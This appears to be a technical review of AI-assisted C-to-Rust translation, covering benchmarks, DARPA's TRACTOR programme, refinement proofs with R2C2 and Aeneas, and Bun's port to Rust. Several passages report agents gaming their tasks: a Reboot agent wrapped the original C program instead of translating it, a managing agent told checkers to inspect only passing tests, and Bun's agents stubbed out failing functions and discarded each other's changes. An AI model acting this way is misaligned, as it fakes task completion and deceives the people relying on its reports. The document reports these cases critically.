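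The translation did not work, though. The researchers had withheld the project's tests, so the model's only feedback came from the compiler. `git help` ran correctly, but `git blame` crashed immediately because the translation compared two addresses instead of the data stored at them. The model had also left several file operations as empty stubs, which compile. Repairs with an AI assistant took eight person-hours and cost about $6.50. After that, the project's benchmark script ran without crashing, and `git blame` gave exactly the right output on Git's own repository.

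The third approach gives the whole program to an agent. In *Agentic translation of C to Rust*, Schesch and Ernst describe a system of this kind from Amazon and the University of Washington. The agent reads all the source files, plans the work, and can hand parts of a large project to other agents. It is instructed to reproduce bugs in the C code, not fix them. A second agent then builds the C code as a library, writes tests that run both versions on the same inputs, and repairs the Rust wherever the outputs differ. Comparing two programs in this way is called differential testing. The C code supplies the expected outputs, so the agent doesn't need a hand-written test suite.

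Schesch and Ernst compare the methods on 21 programs averaging 984 lines:

| Method | Test cases passed | Lines of unsafe code |
|---|---|---|
| C2Rust | 80% | 1,550 |
| C2Rust with clean-up by a model (C2SaferRust) | 80% | 871 |
| Function by function (SmartC2Rust) | 100% | 8 |
| Whole-program agent | 95% | 0 |

On these programs, the function-by-function system did slightly better than the agent on correctness. The comparison may favour it, because the programs and the results for every system except the agent come from SmartC2Rust's own paper.

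The agent's best results are on CRUST-Bench, a set of 100 C projects averaging 958 lines, each with a Rust interface to fill in. When the benchmark appeared, OpenAI's o1 solved 15% of the tasks, or 37% with feedback from the compiler and tests. GPT-5 later reached 70%. Five of the projects have tests that no correct program can pass, and the agent solved 86 of the other 95. When it had to write its own tests, it solved 80. The second score is a better guide to real projects, which rarely come with tests designed for a translation.

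About 2% of the agent's code on CRUST-Bench was unsafe. Two experienced Rust programmers rated a sample of its correct translations 3.0 out of 5 for style, compared with 1.0 for C2Rust. Schesch and Ernst say the agent is slower and more expensive than C2Rust, without giving figures, and they had not tried it on programs longer than 10,000 lines.

### Reboot and the six interpreters

Wang and colleagues translated larger programs with Reboot, a system built on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It works on interpreters, where a single feature such as exception handling can affect code in many files. Reboot first removes features from the C program, a few at a time, until very little is left. For mujs, a JavaScript interpreter, the smallest version could only print text. Reboot then translates the smallest version into Rust and restores the features step by step, running tests at each stage. Because every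 stage is a complete program, the agents can reorganise its data structures.

All six translations passed every test available to Reboot, and none contained unsafe blocks. The researchers also wrote new tests, withheld them from Reboot, and took the expected outputs from the original C programs.

| Program interprets | Lines of C | New tests passed | Cost | Hours | Human interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
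| Awk | 6,332 | 79% | $714 | 36 | 1 |
| Calculator language | 7,525 | 79% | $463 | 28 | 1 |
| Wren | 8,325 | 92% | $950 | 46 | 8 |
| Subset of C | 8,486 | 70% | $971 | 46 | 4 |
| JavaScript | 17,090 | 75% | $958 | 45 | 4 |
| Subset of Python | 23,271 | 62% | $1,782 | 91 | 11 |

A user who had only the supplied tests would not have known that results fell from 100% on those tests to between 62% and 92% on new ones. Wang and colleagues ran the C2Rust versions only on the supplied tests, so it's unknown whether those unsafe translations would have kept more of the original behaviour.

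Removing features first helped. Without that step, the share of new tests passed was 6 to 20 percentage points lower for the five programs Reboot could still finish. Of the official JavaScript tests that the C version passes, the full system's translation passed 84%, compared with 36% without the step.

The Rust programs were slower than the C versions. On a typical test, five of the six took 1.28 to 1.51 times as long, and total time across all tests was 1.16 to 2.62 times as long. Each human intervention took one of the researchers about five minutes and consisted of written guidance, such as telling an agent that every test must pass. Someone less familiar with the system might need longer. Writing new tests took another 10 to 20 hours per program.

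Agents sometimes cheated when the task was too hard. One agent, asked to translate the Python interpreter in one step, wrote a program that ran the original C version, and another agent caught this. In a second attempt, the agent managing the work told the checking agents to look only at tests that already passed. Neither attempt produced a working translation.

### DARPA's TRACTOR programme

TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust), a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, aims to automate the translation of old C code into Rust as good as a skilled Rust developer would write. Wallach (2026) said in a keynote talk that it began in June 2025 with six teams. One of the teams is Intel's, and the programme also funded Schesch and Ernst's work. Galois' *CRISP &amp; CLEAR* describes a joint effort with Immunant and two universities that aims to improve on the verbose, unsafe output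 of tools like C2Rust. *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025) describes ForCLift, a team from four universities with a $5 million award, which aims to produce translations that it can also verify.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates the teams independently. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) reports that the laboratory had released two batteries of small test programs and three larger projects by September. The teams receive some programs six months before an evaluation and never see others in advance. A translation counts as correct if its output, error messages, return code and any library results match the C program's on every test. The evaluators state that passing does not prove the programs equivalent and that the result depends on what the tests cover.

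Undefined behaviour makes it hard to say what "correct" means. Wallach gives the example of a C program that copies a password into an eight-byte buffer, so a long wrong password can overwrite the variable that records whether the login succeeded. Google's Gemini translated it into Rust that simply compares two strings. Most people would call that an improvement, but the evaluators' general rule is that a translation should match whatever the compiled C program consistently does, even when the behaviour is undefined. For now, they exclude tests known to trigger undefined behaviour from the automatic scoring and assess them separately.

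Unsafe code is also hard to score. A Rust library that replaces a C library needs some unsafe code at the boundary, so the evaluators count the operations that require unsafe code rather than measure the size of the unsafe blocks. Even that count can mislead. One team produced a safe function and an unsafe wrapper that was supposed to call it, but the wrapper contained the whole implementation and never called the safe function.

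The public evaluation report on the first battery, as *ORBIT* (2026) describes it, combines the teams' results, so readers cannot tell which team failed on a given program. The more detailed figures come from the researchers themselves. Schesch and Ernst report these for their agent and C2Rust:

| TRACTOR programs | Agent: passed | C2Rust: passed | Agent: unsafe lines | C2Rust: unsafe lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
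| First battery, synthetic (85) | 85 | 85 | 22% | 44% |
| First battery, from real software (38) | 38 | 38 | 37% | 28% |
| Second battery, synthetic (42) | 31 | 38 | 34% | 74% |
| Second battery, from real software (44) | 42 | 42 | 66% | 76% |
| SPHINCS+, one larger project (128 test cases) | 80 | 0 | 14% | 55% |

Schesch and Ernst conclude that their agent outperforms other approaches on correctness, but the two batteries don't support this, since C2Rust passed 203 of their 209 programs and the agent passed 196. The agent's advantage comes from SPHINCS+, a digital signature program whose source files are inconsistent about what one function returns. C2Rust copied the inconsistency into Rust, while the agent resolved it. The agent has a clearer lead on safety. Even in the one row where a larger share of the agent's code is unsafe, it wrote about 1,000 unsafe lines to C2Rust's 3,000, because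 its programs were much shorter.

Intel reports that IDEAS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 fully translated 73 of 80 projects from the second battery without test feedback and 75 with it. With GPT-5.4, the totals were 63 and 70. The scores with feedback are less informative because the model could use the tests on which it was then scored.

### Vulnerabilities that survive translation

To measure the effect on security, Wang and colleagues put 20 publicly reported vulnerabilities back into mujs and translated the result. They then ran the known attack on each version and reviewed the code by hand. Reboot's translation eliminated 14 of the vulnerabilities. In four more, a memory error that might have let an attacker take control became a crash or another contained failure. The other two remained, and both let an attacker crash the interpreter by making it call itself until it runs out of stack space,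 which safe Rust does not prevent.

Arithmetic overflows can also survive translation. In a debug build, Rust stops a program when a number grows too large for its type, but in a release build the number wraps around by default. Farrukh and colleagues used an automatic checker to find 10,375 potential vulnerabilities in their C programs, including 2,859 arithmetic overflows. When they reviewed translations of programs with overflows, they found the flaw had often carried over. Only 0.15% of correct translations used Rust's functions for checking arithmetic. In safe Rust, a wrapped number cannot corrupt memory, but it can still produce a wrong price or let a user past a limit.

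A translation can add faults too. In a program that stores sorted data, a C loop counted down from the last item to make room for a new one. GPT-4o translated it using a Rust range from the larger number to the smaller, which Rust treats as empty. The loop never ran, so the items stayed where they were, and a later search followed a null pointer inside an unsafe block and crashed.

### Re-testing translations that passed

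*Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) measured how much the developers' own checks had missed. Of 34 translation systems that use language models, 11 had both the C and the Rust publicly available in a form that others could run. Hassnain ran both versions on new inputs and counted a difference only where the C behaviour was defined. The released translations from all 11 systems contained defects, 160 in total, and 93 of these were wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs.

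The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations. In 81 of those cases, the check had never compared the two programs on an input that exposed the fault. Some of the defects across the 11 systems are easy to describe:

- The command `tail -c 3` should print the last three bytes of a file. C2SaferRust's version prints the last three lines.
- Syzygy's compression program reportedly passed a million random inputs, all at least ten characters long. It writes nothing when the input is empty, whereas the C program writes a valid compressed file.
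- RustMap's version of the compressor bzip2 puts 5,000 zero bytes at the start of every file. Its developers' check repaired the output with a recovery tool before decompressing it, so they missed a fault that makes the normal decompressor reject the file.
- The search function in PtrTrans's quadtree never looks below the root.

Schesch and Ernst's agent was tested more strictly than most, because it never saw the tests used to judge it. Hassnain still found defects in 36 of the 149 translations re-tested, including 26 that had counted as correct. Fourteen of the 26 differed from the C programs only in how they read numbers. For example, the C programs accept a number with a space in front of it, while Rust's standard conversion rejects it. Another nine crashed when text was missing or wasn't valid UTF-8, the usual encoding. In a program that reads untrusted input, such a crash could let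 attackers shut it down in a way the C version did not allow.

Better tests would catch more of these faults, and models can now write them cheaply. Arvinte and Cornelius had Claude Mythos Preview write tests for 68 of the TRACTOR libraries. On average, the tests exercised 88% of the branches, at a median cost of $4.20 per library. As feedback during translation, they worked as well as tests written by experts. But tests with high coverage can still miss faults, because a test can run a line without trying the value that makes it go wrong. The tests supplied with mujs also ran 88% of its lines of C, and a translation that passed them all still failed a quarter of the new ones.

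A more direct way to judge a set of tests is to plant bugs in a correct program and count how many the tests catch. Only one of the 34 systems had its check tested on translations known to be wrong. Hassnain planted bugs to evaluate the re-test, which caught 91% of them for PtrTrans but only 20% for C2SaferRust, partly because the inputs never reached much of the code. The released translations therefore probably contain more defects than the 160 found so far.

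## Proving that a translated program is right

Unlike a test, a proof can compare a translation with the original on every input. The old program then serves as the specification.

### What refinement requires

Researchers usually define a correct translation as one that refines the original. A behaviour is a record of one possible run as an outside observer sees it: the inputs the program read, the outputs it wrote and the value it returned. Let Beh(P) be the set of all behaviours that program P can have. The Rust program refines the C program if

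Beh(Rust) ⊆ Beh(C)

In words, anything the Rust program can do is something the C program could also have done.

The relation is one-way because C often permits several behaviours where Rust permits only one. In the expression `f() + g()`, a C compiler may call either function first, while Rust always calls `f` first. If the functions print different messages, the C program has two possible behaviours and the Rust program has one. Requiring both programs to have the same set of behaviours would reject a correct translation.

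Undefined behaviour is the extreme case, because C permits anything when an input triggers it. Beh(C) then contains every possible behaviour for that input, so any Rust result is acceptable. For example, if a C function returns `x + 1` for a 32-bit signed number, its behaviour is undefined when `x` is the largest such number. The table compares three translations of this function.

| Input x | C permits | `x + 1`, stopping on overflow | `x.wrapping_add(1)` | Always return 0 |
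|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 2,147,483,647 | Anything | Stops with an error | −2,147,483,648 | 0 |

The first two translations refine the C function. The third does not, but only because of inputs like 5, since C permits its answer for the largest number.

Safe Rust needs this freedom because it cannot reproduce a C program's memory errors. But the same freedom means that a refinement proof can hold for a dangerous translation of buggy code. In the password program that Wallach described, a password that is too long triggers undefined behaviour, so a memory-safe Rust version that admits anyone who types a long enough password would still refine it.

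The Rust program must, however, reproduce any bug that has defined behaviour. If the C program adds a discount instead of subtracting it, the wrong price is its only permitted behaviour, so the Rust program must compute the same price.

There are two ways to obtain refinement proofs. One is to prove the translator correct once, for every program it might translate, as Leroy did for the CompCert compiler. The other, translation validation, checks each translated program against its source, as the seL4 project does with its compiled kernel. Translation validation suits language models because they don't follow a fixed procedure that anyone could prove correct in advance.

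### How R2C2 relates a C array to a Rust vector

Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026), in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, describe R2C2, a tool in which AI agents write refinement proofs and Rocq checks them. Their running example is a function that reports whether an array contains a duplicate. In slightly altered form, the C version is

```
bool has_duplicate(const int *nums, size_t count) {
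  int copy[count];
  memcpy(copy, nums, count * sizeof(int));
  sort(copy, copy + count);
  for (size_t k = 1; k < count; k++) {
    if (copy[k - 1] == copy[k]) { return true; }
  }
  return false;
}
```

and the Rust version is

```
pub fn has_duplicate(nums: &[i32]) -> bool {
    let mut copy = nums.to_vec();
    copy.sort();
    copy.windows(2).any(|pair| pair[0] == pair[1])
}
```

Both programs copy the array, sort the copy and look for equal neighbours. Proving that they behave the same way is difficult for two reasons. First, the existing formal definitions of C and Rust describe values and memory in different terms, so "the same behaviour" has no exact meaning across the two languages. R2C2 avoids this by compiling both programs to LLVM IR, an intermediate language that the Clang and Rust compilers both use between source code and machine code. It then compares the compiled programs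 using one formal definition of LLVM IR.

Second, the two languages store the same data differently, even after compilation. The C copy is a block of numbers on the stack, while the Rust copy is a vector, a small record that holds a capacity, a length and the address of a separate block of numbers. R2C2 connects them through a common abstraction, a value that both layouts represent. For an array and a vector, this value is a list. The proof tracks the claim that the C array and the Rust vector represent the same list, whatever its contents.

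The proof then follows the two programs side by side.

1. Both programs receive the same list, each in its own layout, and copy it.
2. Both call their library's `sort`. The specification of each `sort` states that it leaves the same numbers in sorted order, so the two copies still represent the same list. Nobody has to examine how either function sorts.
3. Both programs enter a loop. The invariant is that when the C loop is at position k, the Rust loop is looking at the pair that starts at k − 1. They therefore compare the same two numbers. Either both stop with the same answer or both continue with the invariant intact.
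4. Both return the same result, and the original array still represents the list they received.

This side-by-side comparison is one link in a longer chain. If A refines B and B refines C, then A refines C, so the full proof can pass through intermediate programs:

```
Rust program
  refines  Rust program with its library calls expanded
  refines  C program with its library calls expanded,
           plus notes that track the shared values
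  refines  C program with the notes
  refines  C program
```

Only the second link depends on the particular program. Kim and colleagues proved the other three in advance for all programs.

The process uses two agents. The first decides which arguments correspond, for example that C's pointer and count together match Rust's single slice. Ordinary software then generates the theorem and most of the proof, and the second agent writes the rest. This agent may edit only its own proof files, and the tool rejects added axioms and unproved gaps, so most of the tricks described earlier wouldn't work. If the agent reports that the theorem is false, it must supply an input on which the programs differ, and R2C2 runs both programs to confirm the difference.

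Users still have reason to check the first agent's choices, because those choices become part of the theorem. If a translation swapped two integer arguments by mistake and the agent matched them in the swapped order, the proof could succeed even though every caller that kept the old order would get wrong answers.

### Results on 519 translations

Kim and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol translate 519 C programs into Rust and GPT-6.1 Sol write the proofs. The programs average 13 lines, and most implement a short algorithm on numbers, strings or arrays.

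| Outcome | Translations |
|---|---|
| Proved correct | 486 |
| Shown to be wrong | 3 |
| Counterexample that proved to be a false alarm | 23 |
| Unsupported feature | 7 |

One of the three wrong translations fails only on extremely long strings. The C program stores a string's length in a 32-bit number. If the string has 2³² + 3 characters, the stored length wraps around to 3, and the program processes only three characters. The Rust version stores the same length but goes through the whole string, so it runs past the end of its array and stops with an error. The other two translations stop when the computer runs out of memory, whereas the C programs receive a null pointer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that many users would accept this last difference.

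The last two rows of the table contain 30 translations with neither a proof nor a real counterexample. The 23 false alarms occurred because R2C2 compares compiled programs. In 20 of them, a signed number overflowed, which is undefined in the C source, but the compiler had given the overflow a definite result. The Rust program behaved differently from the compiled C program, though in a way the C source permits. In the other three, the C program read past the end of a row in a two-dimensional array. Four of the seven unsupported programs used data structures that refer to themselves, such as linked lists, which are common in real C code.

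Only three of the 519 translations were wrong, so a current model rarely makes mistakes on programs this short. Hassnain's re-tests found far more defects, but in translations that were often much larger and came from a range of models. So far, R2C2 has been most useful on short programs, where it is least needed because errors are rare.

A verdict took 23.3 minutes and cost $2.91 on average. The medians were lower, at 13.0 minutes and $1.09, because a few hard programs raised the averages. The most expensive program, which has three nested loops, took more than five and a half hours and cost $44. In a comparison on seven hard programs, GPT-6.1 Sol was the cheapest of four models at $27 per program. A model with a lower price per token needed so many more tokens that it cost $41, and it failed to finish one of the proofs.

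The largest test was QOI, an image compression library with 312 lines of C. Proving the functions that read and write image files correct took 12.6 and 7.0 hours, or about 3.8 minutes per line, compared with about 1.8 minutes per line for the benchmark programs. Two functions are too few to establish a trend, but at the QOI rate, 100,000 lines of C would take about 6,300 hours of agent time. Agents could divide the work, provided the tool supported everything in the program.

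### What the proofs leave out

R2C2 handles one public function at a time. For a larger library, Kim and colleagues suggest proving each pair of functions separately. If the functions share hidden data, such as the running count in the earlier `keep_positive` example, someone would also have to prove that the data in the two versions still matches between calls.

The researchers chose restrictions on the inputs by hand, such as requiring a list to be non-empty or a number to be positive. These restrictions work like preconditions, so the proof doesn't cover inputs they exclude.

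The trusted base includes Rocq's kernel, the formal definition of LLVM IR, the software that reads the compiled files, and the models of library functions. Kim and colleagues proved that their specifications of C library functions match their models of those functions, but they assume the specifications of 49 Rust library functions. Applying the result to the C source and the final machine code also requires trusting both compilers. The method assumes the translation contains no unsafe Rust.

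Its treatment of files is still basic. In the QOI proof, both programs must open, read and close files in matching steps. If the C program read a file in several pieces and the Rust program read it in one, the proof would fail even if both ended up with the same data. Running time is not part of a behaviour, so a Rust program can refine a C program even if it runs a hundred times slower.

### Bounded and symbolic checks

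Older tools give weaker guarantees. *VERT* (2024) compiles the C program to WebAssembly, a portable low-level code, and mechanically converts that into Rust. The result should behave like the original but is unreadable, so a language model writes a readable version, and a bounded model checker compares it with the mechanical one. The checker covers many inputs at once but only a fixed number of iterations of each loop. With Anthropic's Claude 2, 42% of the programs passed this check and 54% passed differential testing.

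*RustAssure* (Bai and Palit, 2025) uses symbolic execution. It runs each C function and its translation with unknowns as inputs, obtains a formula for every value the function returns, and compares the formulas as diagrams. If the diagrams match exactly, it treats the values as equivalent. This is simpler than using a logic solver, but it can miss equivalent formulas that are written differently, such as `x + x` and `2 * x`.

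Bai and Palit had several models translate five C codebases into Rust. With GPT-4o, 158 of 176 functions compiled, and 237 of the 328 values those functions returned matched the C version's. One bug was in a function that decodes text. Given the invalid bytes C2 41, the C version reports the first byte, while the Rust version reports a half-decoded value, 02. The library's own tests don't check that value. Symbolic execution covered only part of the Rust code, from 72% to 96% of instructions.

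Kim and colleagues ran both tools on the 519 translations they had used for R2C2.

| Tool | Accepted | Reported a difference | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2C2 | 486 | 26 | 7 |
| VERT | 158 | 132 | 229 |
| RustAssure | 147 | 74 | 298 |

VERT reported a difference in 132 translations. R2C2 had proved 120 of these correct, and VERT's reports on all 120 were wrong. In 65, VERT gave a function invalid inputs, such as an array of the wrong length. In 32, it required identical outputs when refinement allowed them to differ, for example where the C behaviour was undefined. The other 23 came from errors in how VERT prepared the code. Neither tool produced a valid counterexample for any of the three wrong translations.

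The programs come from VERT's benchmark, which should have helped VERT. But Kim and colleagues chose R2C2's common abstractions and library models to fit that benchmark, so R2C2's lead might be smaller on other programs.

### Heimdall and bugs in the original

*HEIMDALL* (Dasu, Santra and colleagues, 2026) applies symbolic execution to eBPF programs, small programs that Linux loads into its kernel to monitor the system or filter network traffic. The kernel accepts an eBPF program only if its own checker can establish that the program stays within permitted memory and eventually stops. These limits make full coverage more realistic than for ordinary C, where a loop may run any number of times.

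A language model translates the C into Rust, and Heimdall runs the compiled C and Rust symbolically. It then uses the logic solver Z3 to check whether any input could make them return different values, store different data or send different output. Heimdall found 109 of 115 real programs equivalent to their translations and three partly equivalent. The other three were too complex for it to finish checking.

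When the two versions differ, the translation may be wrong, or the Rust may have removed a bug in the C. For example, the C version of `filetop` copies 4,096 bytes from kernel memory for each file name, although most names are far shorter, so it exposes neighbouring kernel memory to ordinary programs. The Rust library that Heimdall uses stops at the end of the name, and making the Rust match the C would bring the leak back.

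Dasu and colleagues therefore prove what they call conditional equivalence. The C program and its translation must agree on every run in which the C program avoids a declared list of safety failures. A language model examines each difference and decides whether to repair the translation or report a bug in the original. The researchers found nine bugs in the original programs this way, and developers have fixed eight.

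The equivalence results depend on Heimdall's own symbolic execution engine and on Z3. Unlike R2C2, Heimdall doesn't produce a proof that a separate checker could confirm.

### Verified lifting

The ForCLift team in DARPA's TRACTOR programme plans to use verified lifting. A tool works out a short, high-level description of what a piece of old code computes, proves that the description matches the code, and then generates new code from the description. For `keep_positive`, the description would be roughly "the elements of `src` that are greater than zero, in order, and a count of the rest". The new code can have a completely different structure from the old, and the description can later serve as a specification.

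Barrett-Wilt quotes Alvin Cheung, one of the project's leaders, as saying that the approach had worked in several fields but that translating C to Rust was "still a complex and unsolved problem". The team is building formal models of both languages. If the models described behaviour in the same terms, researchers could compare C and Rust source directly and avoid the false alarms R2C2 raises when it compares compiled programs.

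### From safe Rust to Lean

All the methods so far compare the new program with the old one. A team can also prove that the new program meets a specification, and translating C into safe Rust first makes this much easier. In C, any two pointers may refer to the same memory, so a proof has to account for the possibility that a write through one might change what the other reads. In safe Rust, if a program can write through a reference, it can't use any other reference to the same memory at the same time.

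Aeneas, a tool that translates safe Rust into Lean, takes advantage of this rule. Take a function that adds a fee to a balance:

```
fn add_fee(balance: &mut u32, fee: u32) {
    *balance += fee;
}
```

Aeneas would turn it into roughly this Lean function:

```
def add_fee (balance fee : U32) : Result U32 :=
  balance + fee
```

The Rust function changes the balance in memory, while the Lean function takes the old balance and returns the new one. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) explains that this translation is valid because nothing else can access the balance while the Rust reference to it exists. Aeneas also turns loops into recursive functions. The `Result` type records the function's outcome. According to *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026), the three possible outcomes are a normal return, a panic (Rust's term for stopping with an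 error) and a run that never ends.

Someone can then state and prove a theorem about the Lean function:

```
theorem add_fee_correct (balance fee : U32)
    (h : balance.val + fee.val ≤ U32.max) :
    ∃ r, add_fee balance fee = ok r ∧
         r.val = balance.val + fee.val
```

The theorem states that if the sum fits into 32 bits (condition `h`), the function returns normally with the right total. Without `h`, the theorem would be false, because the addition could overflow. The translation thus exposes details that are easy to overlook in the Rust source. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026), the proofs for seven small Rust programs had to deal with overflow, array bounds and termination, and one program remained unproved.

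The translator is part of the trusted base. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* cites an analysis which found that the output of a similar tool, Hax, did not always mean the same as the Rust. The evidence for Aeneas is better. *Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust* (2026) describes a mathematical result that connects the model behind Aeneas to a more conventional model of Rust with memory. That result is about the method, and the software that implements it could still have bugs. The paper also uses Aeneas to prove automatically that a reorganised Rust function is equivalent to its earlier version, which would be useful for cleaning up translated code.

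Microsoft uses Aeneas to verify the Rust version of its cryptographic library SymCrypt. A 2026 talk from the Lean project reports that the engineers write ordinary Rust, not just a subset that is easy to verify. They keep adding optimisations for particular processors, and the proofs are updated to match. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) notes that Aeneas keeps the proofs separate from the Rust code, while some other verifiers require specifications and proofs in the source code.

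The talk quotes Son Ho, who works on SymCrypt, as saying that the team verifies code faster than it can write it. He is describing his own project and gives no figures. Proofs about the Lean functions also do not cover running time, because a Lean function's result does not record how long the computation took. This matters in cryptography, where small differences in a program's running time can reveal a secret key.

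Google engineers are building a tool called Anneal to extend the approach to unsafe Rust. Developers write Lean specifications in comments in their Rust code. If an unsafe operation cannot be analysed, developers state what it does as an assumption, which adds to the trusted base.

### Software rewritten in Lean

Some projects skip Rust and write the program in Lean. The best-known example is zlib, a C compression library that a huge amount of software uses. De Moura describes the experiment in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). Claude wrote a readable Lean version, ran the library's existing tests on it, and proved theorems about it. The main theorem is that for any data smaller than one gigabyte and any compression level,

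decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

The size limit was a side effect of how Claude built the proof. A later version of the theorem lets the caller choose the limit.

Senjak (2018) had already proved a result of this kind in Coq in a doctoral thesis, for a compressor that uses the same underlying format. The advance is that people did little of the work. De Moura says human guidance was minimal, although *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) reports about 660 Claude Code sessions.

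The theorem relates two Lean functions to each other and doesn't cover the C library. Only the tests connect the new program to the old one, so the Lean version could still compress some file in a way that other software can't read. De Moura therefore claims too much when he writes that passing the tests confirmed that the Lean version behaves like the original.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* gives independent evidence about the code's quality. More than 105 million fuzzing runs found no memory errors in the Lean code, apart from the fault in Lean's runtime described earlier. They also found that a 156-byte ZIP file could crash the program by declaring an absurdly large size for a file inside it. No theorems had been proved about the part of the program that reads ZIP archives.

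A developer can also work from a published standard. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes writing a decompressor for the Zstandard format in Lean this way. Language models then proved that a function builds the decompressor's decoding tables correctly. The theorem covers facts that a fast decoder relies on without checking, such as every step leading to a valid position in the table. The proof took about 20 minutes and a fraction of the quota on a $20 monthly subscription.

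However, the models had to change the code to make it easier to prove correct, and the finished decompressor is ten times slower than the standard one. De Moura suggests writing a simple program first, treating it as the specification, and proving that a faster program is equivalent to it. For zlib, that last step was still under way when he wrote.

There is less evidence about moving existing software into Dafny or Verus. Yan and colleagues generated Dafny translations from Python but used them only as training data. Verus checks Rust directly, so a team could translate its C into Rust and then add specifications. Lean is also becoming an alternative to Dafny. In preliminary results from the Lean project's talk, Velvet, a Dafny-style verifier built in Lean, was faster than Dafny on 24 of 27 benchmarks.

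### The old program or a specification as the target

The two goals suit different situations.

| | Same as the old program | Meets a specification |
|---|---|---|
| Needed in advance | The old program | A statement of what the software must do |
| Bugs with defined behaviour | The new program keeps them | The proof fails if the specification rules them out |
| Undefined behaviour in C | Anything is allowed | The specification decides |
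| Behaviour nobody wrote down | The new program keeps it | The new program may change it |
| After a deliberate change | The theorem no longer applies | The team can prove the same theorem again |

Proving equivalence is especially useful in a large migration because nobody has to write a specification. It also protects undocumented behaviour that other software depends on. But once developers fix a bug or add a feature, the new program is meant to differ from the old one, and the proof no longer describes it. A team could therefore prove equivalence for the whole program at the time of the move and write specifications only for the parts where errors would do the most damage.

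Refinement can also preserve earlier verification work. If the C program meets a specification and the Rust program refines it, the Rust program meets the specification too. A Rust version of seL4 with a refinement proof could therefore keep the kernel's original correctness result, as long as both proofs used compatible definitions of C. However, refinement may not preserve secrecy. If a C function may return any number, a Rust version that always returns the user's PIN refines it, because the PIN is one of the permitted numbers.

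## Large rewrites in practice: reports, costs and risks

The largest program in the R2C2 experiments had 312 lines. Products that people use every day can be more than a thousand times larger. One such product is Bun, a toolkit for building and running JavaScript programs, which gets over 22 million downloads a month. The team that ported Bun to Rust in 2026 relied on tests rather than proofs.

### Bun's port from Zig to Rust

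*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), by Bun's creator, describes the port in detail. Sumner has an interest in the port's success, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language that, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. JavaScript frees memory automatically, and Bun's developers often made mistakes in code that had to combine the two approaches. Sumner lists a sample of 13 bugs fixed in Bun's last Zig release. Five were memory leaks, four were uses of memory after it had been freed, and two were out-of-bounds memory accesses. The others were a double free and a race between threads.

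He had about 50 workflows, each a scripted loop of AI agents, translate the program in 11 days. The work went roughly as follows.

1. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude on a guide that matched Zig patterns with Rust ones. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data has to stay in memory and recorded the answers in a table.
2. After a trial on three files, agents translated all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust, two looked for faults, and another made the corrections.
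3. Agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors.
4. They got Bun's commands to run, and then its tests to pass.

Up to 64 agents worked at once, and Sumner was the only engineer supervising them. He kept Bun's architecture and asked for a close translation, to be tidied up later.

The agents made some serious mistakes. Early on, they disrupted each other's work by running commands that discarded or hid uncommitted changes. Later, when Sumner asked them to make the code compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stubs. In response, he changed their instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. Under one new rule, the reviewing agents had to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it.

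The reviewing agents saw only the changed code, not the reasoning behind it. In one case, they caught Rust code that passed memory to a C library and then freed it while the library still needed it. The code had compiled without errors because Rust's compiler can't check what a C library does with a pointer.

### Tests, unsafe code and regressions

Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the new version. On Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests with about 1.4 million checks. Sumner reports that the team skipped or deleted none of the tests, and that the port passed on all six platforms before he merged it on 14 May.

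About 27,000 of the 780,000 lines of Rust, or 3.5%, are in unsafe blocks. Most of these blocks are single lines that use a pointer from C++ or call a C library. Rust's compiler doesn't check the roughly 20% of Bun's own code that is still C++, or the several large C and C++ libraries that Bun embeds. A digest of Bun's code changes, *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), lists 36 security fixes in the week of the merge, along with work to remove undefined behaviour. It doesn't show how many of these problems were already in the Zig version.

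By 8 July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, all of them fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In simplified form, one of them was

```
// Zig: runs in every build
assert(graph.insert(file) == expected);

// Rust: disappears from release builds
debug_assert!(graph.insert(file) == expected);
```

Rust removes the second statement from release builds, including the call that inserts the file. The debug build worked, but some web projects failed in the release build when a developer edited a file.

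Bun 1.4, the first stable release in Rust, came out on 20 August. Sumner's *Bun v1.4.1* (2026) lists fixes for at least five things that 1.4.0 broke, such as a command that saved its output in the wrong folder. The port may not have caused them, because 1.4.0 also added many features. Sumner's *Bun v1.4.3* (2026) reports another 166 fixed issues in October, but the number of fixes doesn't measure the quality of the port.

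Zig's creator, Kelley, objects in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) that the tests cannot justify so much trust. They missed many bugs in the Zig code, he argues, so there is little reason to expect them to catch the bugs in a million new lines. The 19 regressions support his objection, since the tests missed all of them. But the port also had two safeguards that the Zig code lacked. Rust's compiler checked it, and the reviewing agents could compare it with the original code.

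Kelley also disputes some of the claimed benefits. Sumner measured speed gains of 2% to 5% and attributes them to a cross-language optimisation, which Kelley says Zig had supported all along. The gains are therefore weak evidence for changing languages.

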